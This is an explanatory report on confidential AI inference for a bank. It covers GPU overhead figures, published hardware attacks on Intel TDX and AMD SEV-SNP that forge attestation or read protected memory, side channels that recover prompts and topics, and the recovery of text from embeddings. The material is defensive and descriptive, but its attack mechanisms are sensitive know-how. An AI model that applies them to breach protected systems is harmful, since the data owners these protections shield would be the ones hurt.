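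In the same tests, transfers from the processor to the GPU slowed from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. This matters little for a question and its passages, since even a 10,000-word prompt is only about 60 kilobytes, but much more when the server loads the model at startup. A model with about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load with the standard software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight parallel channels to the GPU in advance.

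Small operations are a bigger problem while the model is running, because protection adds a fixed delay to each one. The processor controls the GPU by sending it many short commands. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that each command took about 3.5 microseconds on a B200 without protection and 15.7 with it. They also simulated one step of text generation, in which the GPU writes one token for each request it is handling. The step needed about 181 commands. When the processor sent them one by one, protection lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the commands in advance and started them all with a single command, a technique called a CUDA graph, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

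Real model servers often record only parts of the sequence. Suppose a server still sends 185 commands per step, the number Asad and Grunseid give for vLLM, a popular open-source model server. At 12 microseconds each, protection adds about 2.2 milliseconds to every step. Suppose also that a step for a batch of $B$ requests normally takes $4 + 0.1B$ milliseconds. The share of throughput (tokens per second) that the server loses is then

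$$\text{loss} = \frac{2.2}{4 + 0.1B + 2.2}$$

| Requests in the batch | Normal step | Protected step | Added time divided by requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 ms | 6.3 ms | 2.2 ms | 35% |
| 8 | 4.8 ms | 7.0 ms | 0.28 ms | 31% |
| 64 | 10.4 ms | 12.6 ms | 0.03 ms | 17% |
| 128 | 16.8 ms | 19.0 ms | 0.02 ms | 12% |

A bigger batch spreads the fixed overhead across more requests, so the server loses less of its capacity. Each step still takes 2.2 milliseconds longer, so a 300-token answer takes about 0.7 seconds longer to finish.

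Protection also stops a model server from preparing the next step while the GPU is still returning the last token, as it normally would. The program that asks for the token has to wait until the copy is complete, and the GPU sits idle in the meantime. Asad and Grunseid measured this on one B200, where the standard version of SGLang, another popular model server, lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput. NVIDIA's fix moves the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program can continue. With this and related patches, a larger model lost at most 0.6 percent of its throughput as the number of simultaneous requests varied, and at most 6.5 percent as prompt and answer lengths varied.

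Asad and Grunseid think the number of commands slows vLLM most, while Yin and Wang blame a few small copies to the GPU in each step. Those copies took 44 times as long with protection on. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed by switching off one scheduling option. They tested with 128 simultaneous requests and Asad and Grunseid with eight, which may explain part of the disagreement.

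A model too large for one GPU loses more speed, because the GPUs exchange partial results many times per token. Blackwell chips encrypt these exchanges. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth between GPUs fell by about 10 to 18 percent, and that a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They attribute the loss to encryption. Verma and Drean doubt that encryption explains the delay on small exchanges, since they measured almost the same delay on Hopper chips, which do not encrypt this traffic. They suspect the GPU's firmware. Both teams recommend splitting a model across no more GPUs than it needs.

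Newer hardware could remove the staging area by using TDISP, a standard that lets a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible processor, firmware and driver. But in June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the required hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the kind of system they tested.

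### Measured slowdowns

Chrapek and colleagues tested retrieval by running Elasticsearch, a widely used search database, inside TDX on an Intel server. They ranked passages by keyword, by keyword with a second model to reorder the results, and by embedding. Retrieval took 6 to 7 percent longer with TDX than without it. The three methods only find and rank passages, although the paper calls this a full RAG pipeline. In separate tests on a single processor, TDX reduced the speed at which Llama 2 models generated text by about 5.5 to 10.7 percent. Intel supported the research and supplied hardware.

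At that rate, protection would add about 7 milliseconds to a search that normally takes 100. Generation usually takes much longer than retrieval, so the bank should worry more about the model server.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) reports tests of a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. With protection on, Mistral-7B fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a drop of 15 percent, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820, a drop of 17 percent. The paper gives the drops as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the difference by the slower, protected speed.

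The average wait for Mistral's first token rose by 21.8 percent with protection, but the test overloaded the server. Ten requests arrived each second, while in a separate test the same server completed only about 1.5 per second, so the wait of roughly 280 seconds without protection was mostly time in a queue. This increase is therefore a poor guide to normal use. The tests with a fixed number of simultaneous requests are more useful for planning. The protected Qwen server reached its limit at about 32 requests, while the unprotected one kept improving until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without, because only the protected server was already full. A company that measured the slowdown only at light load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

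Asad and Grunseid report the most favourable headline result, a loss of about 1 to 3 percent on well-configured Blackwell systems, compared with 30 to 40 percent with stock software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the technology is fast. However, they repeated the main measurements five times on each side, and NVIDIA's figures, from a server with similar software fixes, are also low. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, also sells confidential inference, but it published some of the largest slowdowns.

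| Test | GPUs | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned SGLang | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned SGLang | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests | About 3% |
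| Asad and Grunseid, stock SGLang | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang, stock vLLM | One B300 | Four Qwen and Gemma models | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean, stock vLLM | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | 30–48% |

The largest differences come from software. The stock servers in the table wait for each token or send many small commands, and the tuned ones mostly avoid both. Load also matters, as Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1 percent when requests arrived slowly enough that the link to the GPU was usually idle. Wang and colleagues did not record where the time went, so it is unclear how much of their 15 to 17 percent loss could be recovered with better software.

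On several GPUs, the bank's agent would probably lose more than the 1 to 3 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured. They used prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, whereas an agent tends to read long passages and write something short, such as a search query. In a test with eight GPUs, the loss rose from about 1 percent to 14 percent when the answers shrank from 2,048 tokens to 256. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so the resulting delay makes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

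Long prompts can make this worse or better, depending on how the operator divides the model between GPUs. With 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 9 percent for prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5 percent for 32,000. Its operators had split the attention calculation, which relates each token to the others, between GPUs. A larger Qwen model, with each attention calculation kept on one GPU, lost 11 percent at the shorter length and 2 percent at the longer. The bank should test its own prompts. A model that fits on one GPU would avoid the problem.

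These tests all use Hopper or Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to unencrypted models for the newer Rubin generation, but gives no measurements.

### When a processor alone is cheaper

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating text with Llama 2 7B on an Intel processor with TDX and on a confidential H100 GPU. For small batches and short prompts, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token because the customer paid for capacity the model did not use. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128.

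Long prompts quickly remove this advantage. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length turned an 86 percent cost advantage for the processor into a 10 percent disadvantage. Retrieval makes prompts long, so the bank would probably do best running the encoder and the index search on the processor and the main language model on a GPU. A processor alone would suit a small model that sorts short messages a few at a time. The prices are from 2025, so the exact crossover point will have moved.

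The workload should also fit on one processor chip. When Chrapek and colleagues ran a model across two chips, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24 percent, partly because the hardware encrypts traffic between the chips and partly because TDX placed data in the wrong chip's memory. A large index that spans two chips could have the same problem.

### ENCLAVEX as a complete design

ENCLAVEX, Schambach and colleagues' system for giving keys to individual programs, combines these parts into one workflow, from the owner's first policy to a running model. Each new virtual machine gets its own entry and identity number in the owner's policy. Once the machine and its GPU pass attestation, the central service marks the machine as attested, so the host cannot start a second copy under the same identity.

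The full attestation, including the application, took about 1.18 seconds, nearly all of it for the virtual machine and GPU. This delay would occur when the bank starts a server, not for every question. In practice, attestation would probably take longer, because the verifier in the test ran on the same physical server, avoiding network delays. The verifier also skipped part of the verification, since the Intel hardware was a pre-production model and the software did not recognise every measurement from the GPU.

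The protected hardware was slow in these tests, with or without ENCLAVEX's extra layer. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 with 128-token prompts and answers. They report a throughput penalty of 35 to 63 percent compared with an unprotected machine, with smaller penalties for larger batches. A 63 percent drop in throughput should have almost tripled the time between tokens, but that time rose by only 35 to 74 percent. The penalties are therefore probably percentages of the protected speed, like those of Wang and colleagues, which would make the actual drop about 26 to 39 percent.

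Old software may be part of the reason. The tests used an early 2025 version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running models. Verma and Drean used a much later version, with changes for confidential computing, and found that protection could add as little as 1 percent to the time between tokens. They used different models and GPUs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Schambach and colleagues tested a model answering prompts without retrieval or tool calls. To use the design, the bank would have to add its retrieval program and tool gateway to the policy as separate applications. It would also have to encrypt the index on disk and attest any remote database, because ENCLAVEX's checks on the model server cover neither.

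## Attacks on the hardware itself

The bank relies on the processor to keep the processor's signing key secret and to control who may read which memory. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers got around both protections on current Intel and AMD servers. Two of the attacks, TEE.fail and DDRop, require someone to open the machine. Four others require only control of its software, which the host operator already has. Chips that work as designed also leak some information to other users of the same server or to someone watching the network.

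### Listening to encrypted memory

A TEE's encrypted data travels to the memory modules over wires that a technician can reach. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between a module and its socket, can record that data.

Intel TDX encrypts memory with a method called AES-XTS. For a 16-byte block of data $P$ at address $a$, the ciphertext is

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

Here $E_K$ is encryption with a secret key, $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR, and $T_a$ is a secret value that depends on the address. Because of $T_a$, the same data has different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

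Suppose the bank's agent writes its verdict on each payment to the same block of memory.

| Payment | Verdict | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 9C41… |
| 2 | Clear | 9C41… |
| 3 | Suspicious | 27E0… |
| 4 | Clear | 9C41… |

An attacker with an interposer cannot decrypt these blocks but can see that payment 3 got a different verdict. If the attacker knows that payment 1 was harmless, they can infer the other verdicts.

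TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, uses the same weakness to recover signing keys. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that signing software looks up entries in a small table, and that each lookup depends on a few bits of a secret number $k$, which is new for every signature. They worked out the ciphertext of each entry and matched the later lookups against it, which gave them $k$. In ECDSA, the scheme that signs attestation reports, part of the signature is

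$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the private key, $h$ is the hash of the signed message, $r$ is the other part of the signature and $n$ is a public constant. An attacker who has the signed message and learns $k$ can solve for $d$. A single signature was enough.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system to route the data they wanted through the one memory channel they could watch.

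The researchers' main target was a 5th-generation Intel Xeon server with an up-to-date attestation status. They extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, which let them sign TDX or SGX reports for any software running anywhere. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips. The keys belonged to the customer's software, so recovering them did not let the researchers forge AMD's reports. The machine supported ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but this feature does not stop someone from reading the encrypted data off the wires.

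### How a stolen processor key undermines the GPU

Chuang and colleagues also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs without learning NVIDIA's signing keys. This worked because the bank relies on software in the virtual machine to check that the GPU the machine uses is the one that signed the GPU attestation report, and it trusts that software only because of the processor's report.

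A dishonest operator with a stolen Intel key can run an ordinary program on an unprotected server and sign a report containing the measurement of the bank's approved software. When the bank asks for evidence about the GPU, the program gets a report from a real confidential GPU in another computer and passes it on. Both reports have valid signatures, so the bank's broker releases the keys. The bank's records then go to the unprotected server, and the real GPU never handles them.

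Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running containers inside TDX. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. A broker that checks both reports itself, like the one in ENCLAVEX, would probably miss this, because software inside the virtual machine would still have to confirm that the two devices share a connection.

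Better protection for Intel's attestation key would not prevent every attack. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential, gives all its validators the same master key, which they hold in SGX enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing Intel's attestation key.

### Old data that still decrypts

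Server TEEs also lack freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the last value the processor wrote. Old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't tell it from new ciphertext. Suppose the bank's tool gateway keeps a setting in memory that controls whether the agent may write to outside addresses.

| Time | Gateway writes | Memory then holds | Gateway reads back |
|---|---|---|---|
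| 9:00 | "Allowed" | "Allowed" | "Allowed" |
| 9:30 | "Blocked", but the attacker drops the write | "Allowed" | "Allowed" |

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, drops writes in this way. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the interposer's parts at $159. Someone must visit the server once to install the interposer, which takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs from software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the motherboard firmware that starts the machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier devices for this type of memory could only observe memory traffic, and only by slowing the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed and changes what the processor reads.

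De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked Intel TDX through its page tables, which map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Intel's trusted firmware fills a new page table with empty entries. In every attempt, the interposer dropped those writes, so the table kept entries that the attackers had prepared, and their own virtual machine could then reach any physical address on the server.

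The attackers used this access in two ways. First, they switched on debug mode in another customer's virtual machine, which let the hypervisor copy its memory in plaintext. The victim's settings use a different encryption key, so the attackers could write only random bits to them, and each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. If attempts are independent and failures do no damage, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The attackers then restored the original settings, and the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

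The second was to overwrite the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, so that Intel's firmware produced a valid report describing someone else's trusted software. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks tampering with other customers' machines but does not prevent this forgery. It would help protect a bank agent that is already running, but would not stop an operator from starting a fake agent and asking the bank's broker for keys.

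SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP and that a simple software patch is not feasible for any of the affected technologies.

Intel's older SGX design for personal computers protected against replayed data and used non-deterministic encryption. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up both protections on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. They think restoring them at that size needs more research.

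### Attacks that need only the host's software

The next four attacks all target AMD SEV-SNP, and none requires physical access to the server. They are more worrying for the bank because a host operator could run them remotely. They are also among the attacks AMD promises to prevent. Intel TDX has had software attacks as well. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites TDXdown and TDXploit, which let a host run a protected virtual machine one instruction at a time and observe it.

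**StackWarp** (January 2026) interferes with a program's stack, the area of memory where it keeps temporary values and its place in the code. A host setting that AMD had not documented turned out to affect the processor's record of where the stack ends, even inside a confidential virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center used it to make programs follow the wrong path or use the wrong data. They got past a password login and ran their own code in the virtual machine's operating system kernel. They also recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature. (RSA software usually computes a signature in two halves, one for each secret prime number, and an error in one half can reveal the other prime.)

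**Fabricked** (April 2026) and **Mior** (November 2026) both attack the Reverse Map Table, AMD's record of who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security processor on the chip fills in this table at start-up. AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted, yet the BIOS configures the internal routes that carry the security processor's data to memory.

In Fabricked, a malicious BIOS left those routes unlocked, and the attackers changed them so that the security processor's writes disappeared. The server still reported a successful start, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Mior sends the writes to a device that the attacker controls. The ETH Zurich team believes the security processor reads its values back to check them, so it used a graphics card, which could return them, according to The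 Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In both attacks, much of the real table stayed empty and the hypervisor could rewrite its protections.

Both attacks let the hypervisor turn on debug mode in a confidential virtual machine that had it switched off. With Fabricked, the attacker could do this after attestation, so the bank's check for debug mode would already have passed. Both could also forge attestation. In Mior's case, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the security processor signed a report containing the false measurement.

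RMPocalypse, an earlier attack from October 2025, corrupted the same table during start-up, also with a 100 percent success rate (The Hacker News, 2025). The Mior team says its flaw is separate from the one behind Fabricked. Three attacks on one start-up step in about 13 months suggest that a fourth is quite possible.

**SKYFALL** (November 2026) reads data left in the processor's cache. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor does not clear the parts of the machine's saved state that it has already loaded. According to the paper, the chip predicts where data sits in the cache from a short hash of its address, so an attacker can sample the protected data by using one of its own addresses with the same hash.

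The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, but they had modified its operating system to pause when the key was in the right place. The Hacker News reports that a real attacker could use an existing technique to step through the virtual machine to that point. This extra work makes SKYFALL look harder to use than Mior.

| Attack | Attacker must control | Affected AMD chips | Demonstrated result | Fixes |
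|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | RSA key from a single faulty signature | Processor updates, July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Confirmed on Zen 5; AMD also patched Zen 3 and Zen 4 | 100% success | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device such as a graphics card | Confirmed on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts | Security processor firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
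| SKYFALL | Hypervisor | EPYC server processors | Register values and a disk key from a test machine | Processor update, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The platform firmware dates are AMD's targets for delivery to server makers. Each maker then has to release a BIOS update, and the cloud provider has to install it, so in December 2026 the bank's rented server may still lack the fixes for Mior or SKYFALL.

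AMD's severity scores are a poor guide to urgency. AMD rated StackWarp 4.6 out of 10 and Fabricked 5.9. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) scores Fabricked as harming the integrity of data but not its confidentiality, although the researchers showed that a host could read a virtual machine's memory. The scoring also gives less weight to attacks that require administrator access. That makes sense for most software, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data from administrators.

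### Leaks from chips that work as designed

A host can learn a lot from encrypted memory by watching which parts of it a program uses. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table and replaces it with a number. If "freight" is always in one place in that table and "salary" in another, the host can work out the text from the sequence of places where the tokenizer looks.

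TDXRay, an attack published in 2026, does this to an unmodified virtual machine on Intel TDX. According to *OTRO* (2026), the host first uses its own prompts to learn where the table's entries are. The layout stays fixed until the program restarts, so the host can follow every later prompt. The reconstructed prompts were over 90 percent similar to the originals across several families of models.

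Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends fixing leaks from memory access patterns in the software inside the TEE. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) finds no new vulnerability in its products and tells developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Cryptographic developers have followed this advice for years, but it is much harder to apply to a whole agent, where the tokenizer, the search index and the tools all handle private text. *OTRO* explores a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the prompt. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 did not cover leaks from access patterns.

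An attacker can use memory timing to learn about another customer's activity on the same server, even when each has a separate GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one customer's GPU repeatedly reads its own data from the server's main memory and times each read. The reads slow down when another customer's GPU is writing to memory through the same controller. The attacker can use the length of each slowdown to estimate how long the other customer's model spent writing an answer, and therefore how long the answer was.

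When the attacker could separate one request from the next, the estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99) if the experimenters had set the answer lengths. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model's own output determined the length. The attack failed completely on about a third of new runs.

The same signal sometimes revealed whether a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. The best result, on a very small model, was 95.5 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on answers. Guessing would score 50 percent. The method found nothing on Mistral-7B, because that model answered the forbidden prompts at full length.

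This attack is probably little threat to the bank for now. It works when a model constantly writes to main memory, typically because it is too big for its GPU. A standard vLLM server that moved data in short bursts leaked nothing in four tests. Song and colleagues used ordinary GPUs, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on confidential ones. They found two defences that reduced the attacker's success to chance or close to it: giving customers separate memory controllers, and having the victim touch a constant 256 megabytes of memory whatever it was doing. They have not measured the overhead of either defence on a busy server.

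Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without access to the server. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not their length. If a server sends one token per packet and encryption adds 80 bytes to each, an observer can subtract 80 bytes from a packet's size to get the token's length.

| Token | "The" | " payment" | " breaks" | " rule" | " 12" |
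|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes of text | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Bytes on the network | 83 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 83 |

*Whisper Leak* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft, trains a program to recognise the topic of a prompt from the sizes of these packets and the gaps between them. Earlier attacks used the length of each token or the total time a response took. Whisper Leak does not recover the words, but the topic alone can be valuable to an attacker, for example when a compliance officer asks about money laundering on the day a particular payment arrives.

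A TEE cannot help, because the packets have already left it. The server could pad all packets to the same size and send them at regular intervals, but this uses more bandwidth and delays the text. It could instead send the whole answer at once, which hides the pattern but not the total length or the time taken. The bank's compliance officers could probably wait a few seconds for a complete answer.

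### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD accept the results of TEE.fail and DDRop but consider physical attacks outside the protection they offer. Intel points out that it published the limits of AES-XTS in 2021: when an attacker has physical access, it gives limited confidentiality and no protection against replayed data. Intel did not issue a vulnerability number for two earlier interposer attacks, and TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope.

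The case for this position is that server TEEs belong in data centres with guards and locked racks, and that customers wanted far more encrypted memory than the older, stronger design could provide. But the guards work for the operator, as in the case of Meta and WhatsApp. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. If the operator controls physical access, that separation depends on the operator's good behaviour. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get the necessary access, including rogue technicians, people who tamper with servers during delivery, and officials with the legal power to demand entry.

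The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated scope supports the researchers' position, since it includes the kind of eavesdropping used in TEE.fail. The Consortium also aims to make attacks by the operator uneconomic, which is harder now that the parts for such an attack cost $159. The remaining deterrents are the difficulty of reaching the server and the risk of getting caught.

AMD has not treated physical attacks consistently. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it describes a physical attack that it calls out of scope but patched as an extra precaution. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it declined to patch another physical attack. Its decisions may depend on whether new firmware can fix the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change the memory encryption in its existing chips.

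The companies did disclose the limit, but "protected from the cloud provider" is still too broad a description of what they sell, which is protection from the provider's software and remote staff. That protection is valuable to a bank that rents from a large provider, since most administrators never go near the servers, but much less so on a blockchain network that anyone can join with their own machine. Chuang and colleagues found this weakness in BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem, where a malicious operator could read secret settings and profit by trading ahead of users without being detected.

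### What a customer can do

The bank should first make its verifier refuse outdated firmware. For Fabricked, AMD publishes the minimum security version to require, such as 28 on EPYC 9004 processors and 5 on the newer 9005 series. Fabricked can forge a measurement, but this check should still work if the verifier reads the version from AMD's certificate for the chip. Someone at the bank needs to read AMD's advisories and raise the minimum whenever AMD fixes another flaw. For StackWarp, the researchers also suggest turning off hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one processor core at once, on machines with especially high integrity requirements. SEV-SNP reports show whether hyperthreading is on.

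A firmware check does not stop TEE.fail, because the stolen key came from a fully updated machine. The bank can instead tie attestation to a known site. Each attestation certificate belongs to one processor, so the provider could give the bank a list of the processors in a secure building. The verifier could then reject keys from any other processor, including keys stolen from servers elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or checks on a server's location. Intel suggests that platform owners show during attestation which machines they control. An insider who steals a key from a listed server would still pass these checks.

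The remaining protection against that insider is control of physical access. The bank could ask for a contract that requires camera recordings, inspection of the memory modules on delivery and after every repair, and two people present whenever anyone opens a server. Checking only at installation would miss an interposer added later. If the bank owned the servers, its own technicians would have physical access instead of the cloud provider's.

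Changing keys regularly limits the damage from a theft that nobody notices. If the bank encrypts its index with a new key each month, someone who stole September's key cannot read October's copy, though they keep whatever they already took. Keys for tools can expire much sooner, perhaps after an hour. But an attacker with a stolen attestation key can ask the broker for each new key. If the bank suspects such a theft, it has to remove the affected processor from its list before it changes anything else.

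## What stored vectors and search patterns reveal

The bank has to encrypt its vector index because an attacker who steals embeddings can often turn them back into text. Even when the index is encrypted, the host operator can watch which parts of it each search reads, and can sometimes work out the question from that.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, so some companies have stored embeddings instead of text to protect privacy. In embedding inversion, an attacker trains a model to write the text that produced a given vector. Morris and colleagues published the best-known method, vec2text, in 2023. It uses two language models. The first makes a rough guess from the stolen vector $e$. The attacker then embeds that guess with the same embedding model, $\phi$, and a second model, the corrector, uses the difference between the two vectors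 to improve the guess:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Corrector}\left(e,\ \phi(x_t),\ e - \phi(x_t),\ x_t\right)$$

Suppose the stolen vector came from "£72,000 paid to Tarn Freight, approved by employee 114". The first guess might be "Payment to a freight company approved by staff". Its embedding is close to the stolen one, and the corrector uses the remaining difference to choose better words. This repeats until new guesses get no closer to the stolen vector. The attacker needs to know which embedding model the bank uses and be able to send text to it, which any paying customer can do if the model is commercial.

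Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this attack on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They trained the attack on about 8.8 million short web passages, which took about 62 hours on five GPUs for the OpenAI model. They then tried to recover 800 texts of each of five kinds, each text 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

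| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health texts behind the 47.4 percent figure were requests to a chatbot that contained words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", and many probably followed stock phrasings that are easy to guess. The figure therefore does not mean that an attacker can read half of a hospital's records. Elaasar and Lopes did not count how often the attack recovered names or numbers. This matters to the bank because a guess that turned £72,000 into £27,000 would fail the exact-match test but still reveal who paid whom. The results come from a single training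 run with at most five rounds of correction, so an attacker who used more rounds might recover more.

The study also has no results for long documents, and the bank's passages are typically a few paragraphs long. Older results suggest that exact recovery becomes rare as texts get longer. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original vec2text experiments. For an earlier OpenAI embedding model, the original experiments had recovered 60.9 percent of 32-token texts exactly but only 8.0 percent of texts of about 81 tokens. The repeat got 8.1 percent for the longer texts. Most of the words were still right, with an overlap between the recovered and original words of 84 on a scale of 0 to 100. On collections with texts of about 127 tokens, the overlap fell to between 36 and 44. An overlap that low is too little to reconstruct a contract but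 could be enough to show what it is about.

Part of this decline comes from how the attacker's model was trained. An inversion model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered fewer than 5 percent of 32-token texts, although short texts are normally easier. An attacker who trained a model on passages as long as the bank's might therefore do better than these figures suggest.

Seputis and colleagues also tested the attack on passwords from a real leak, with 1,000 at each of three difficulty levels. Without any special training, it recovered 36 percent of the easy passwords, 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones. An agent that embeds its notes for long-term memory could accidentally include a password, so the bank should remove credentials from text before embedding it.

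### Adding noise to the vectors

One defence is to add a little random noise to each vector before storing it:

$$\phi_{\text{noisy}}(x) = \phi(x) + \lambda\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. The noise is meant to hurt inversion more than search. We can expect this if the embeddings have length 1. A search score is an inner product with the query, so the noise changes it by only about $\lambda$, because most of the random changes cancel out. But the noise moves the whole vector much further, by about $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ for a vector of $n$ numbers, and the inversion model has to work from the whole vector.

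The table shows this calculation for vectors of 768 numbers. The last column gives the chance that noise reverses the order of two passages whose true scores differ by 0.02.

| Noise strength λ | How far the vector moves | Typical change in a search score | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 44% |
| 1 | 28 | 1 | 49% |

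Seputis and colleagues tested these four strengths on five document collections, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each, and got the best results at 0.01, which fits the table. At 0.1, the noise is almost three times as long as the vector, and the order of close matches is nearly random.

They also tried quantization, which rounds each number in the vector to one of 256 values. Search quality fell by at most about 2 percent on any of the five collections. They scored the recovered text with BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100. Quantization lowered the score from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of debate arguments, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on a collection of short questions.

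Both defences probably look stronger in these tests than they are. The inversion model was trained only on clean vectors, but a real attacker could train one on noisy or rounded vectors. A rounded vector of 768 numbers still takes up 768 bytes, about ten times as much as a 70-character sentence, so it has plenty of room to preserve the text. If the bank rebuilds its index every month with fresh noise, an attacker who steals several versions can average them to cancel out much of the noise.

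Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. For the bank, this means encrypting the index and releasing the key only to an attested retrieval program.

### Why an encrypted index still leaks

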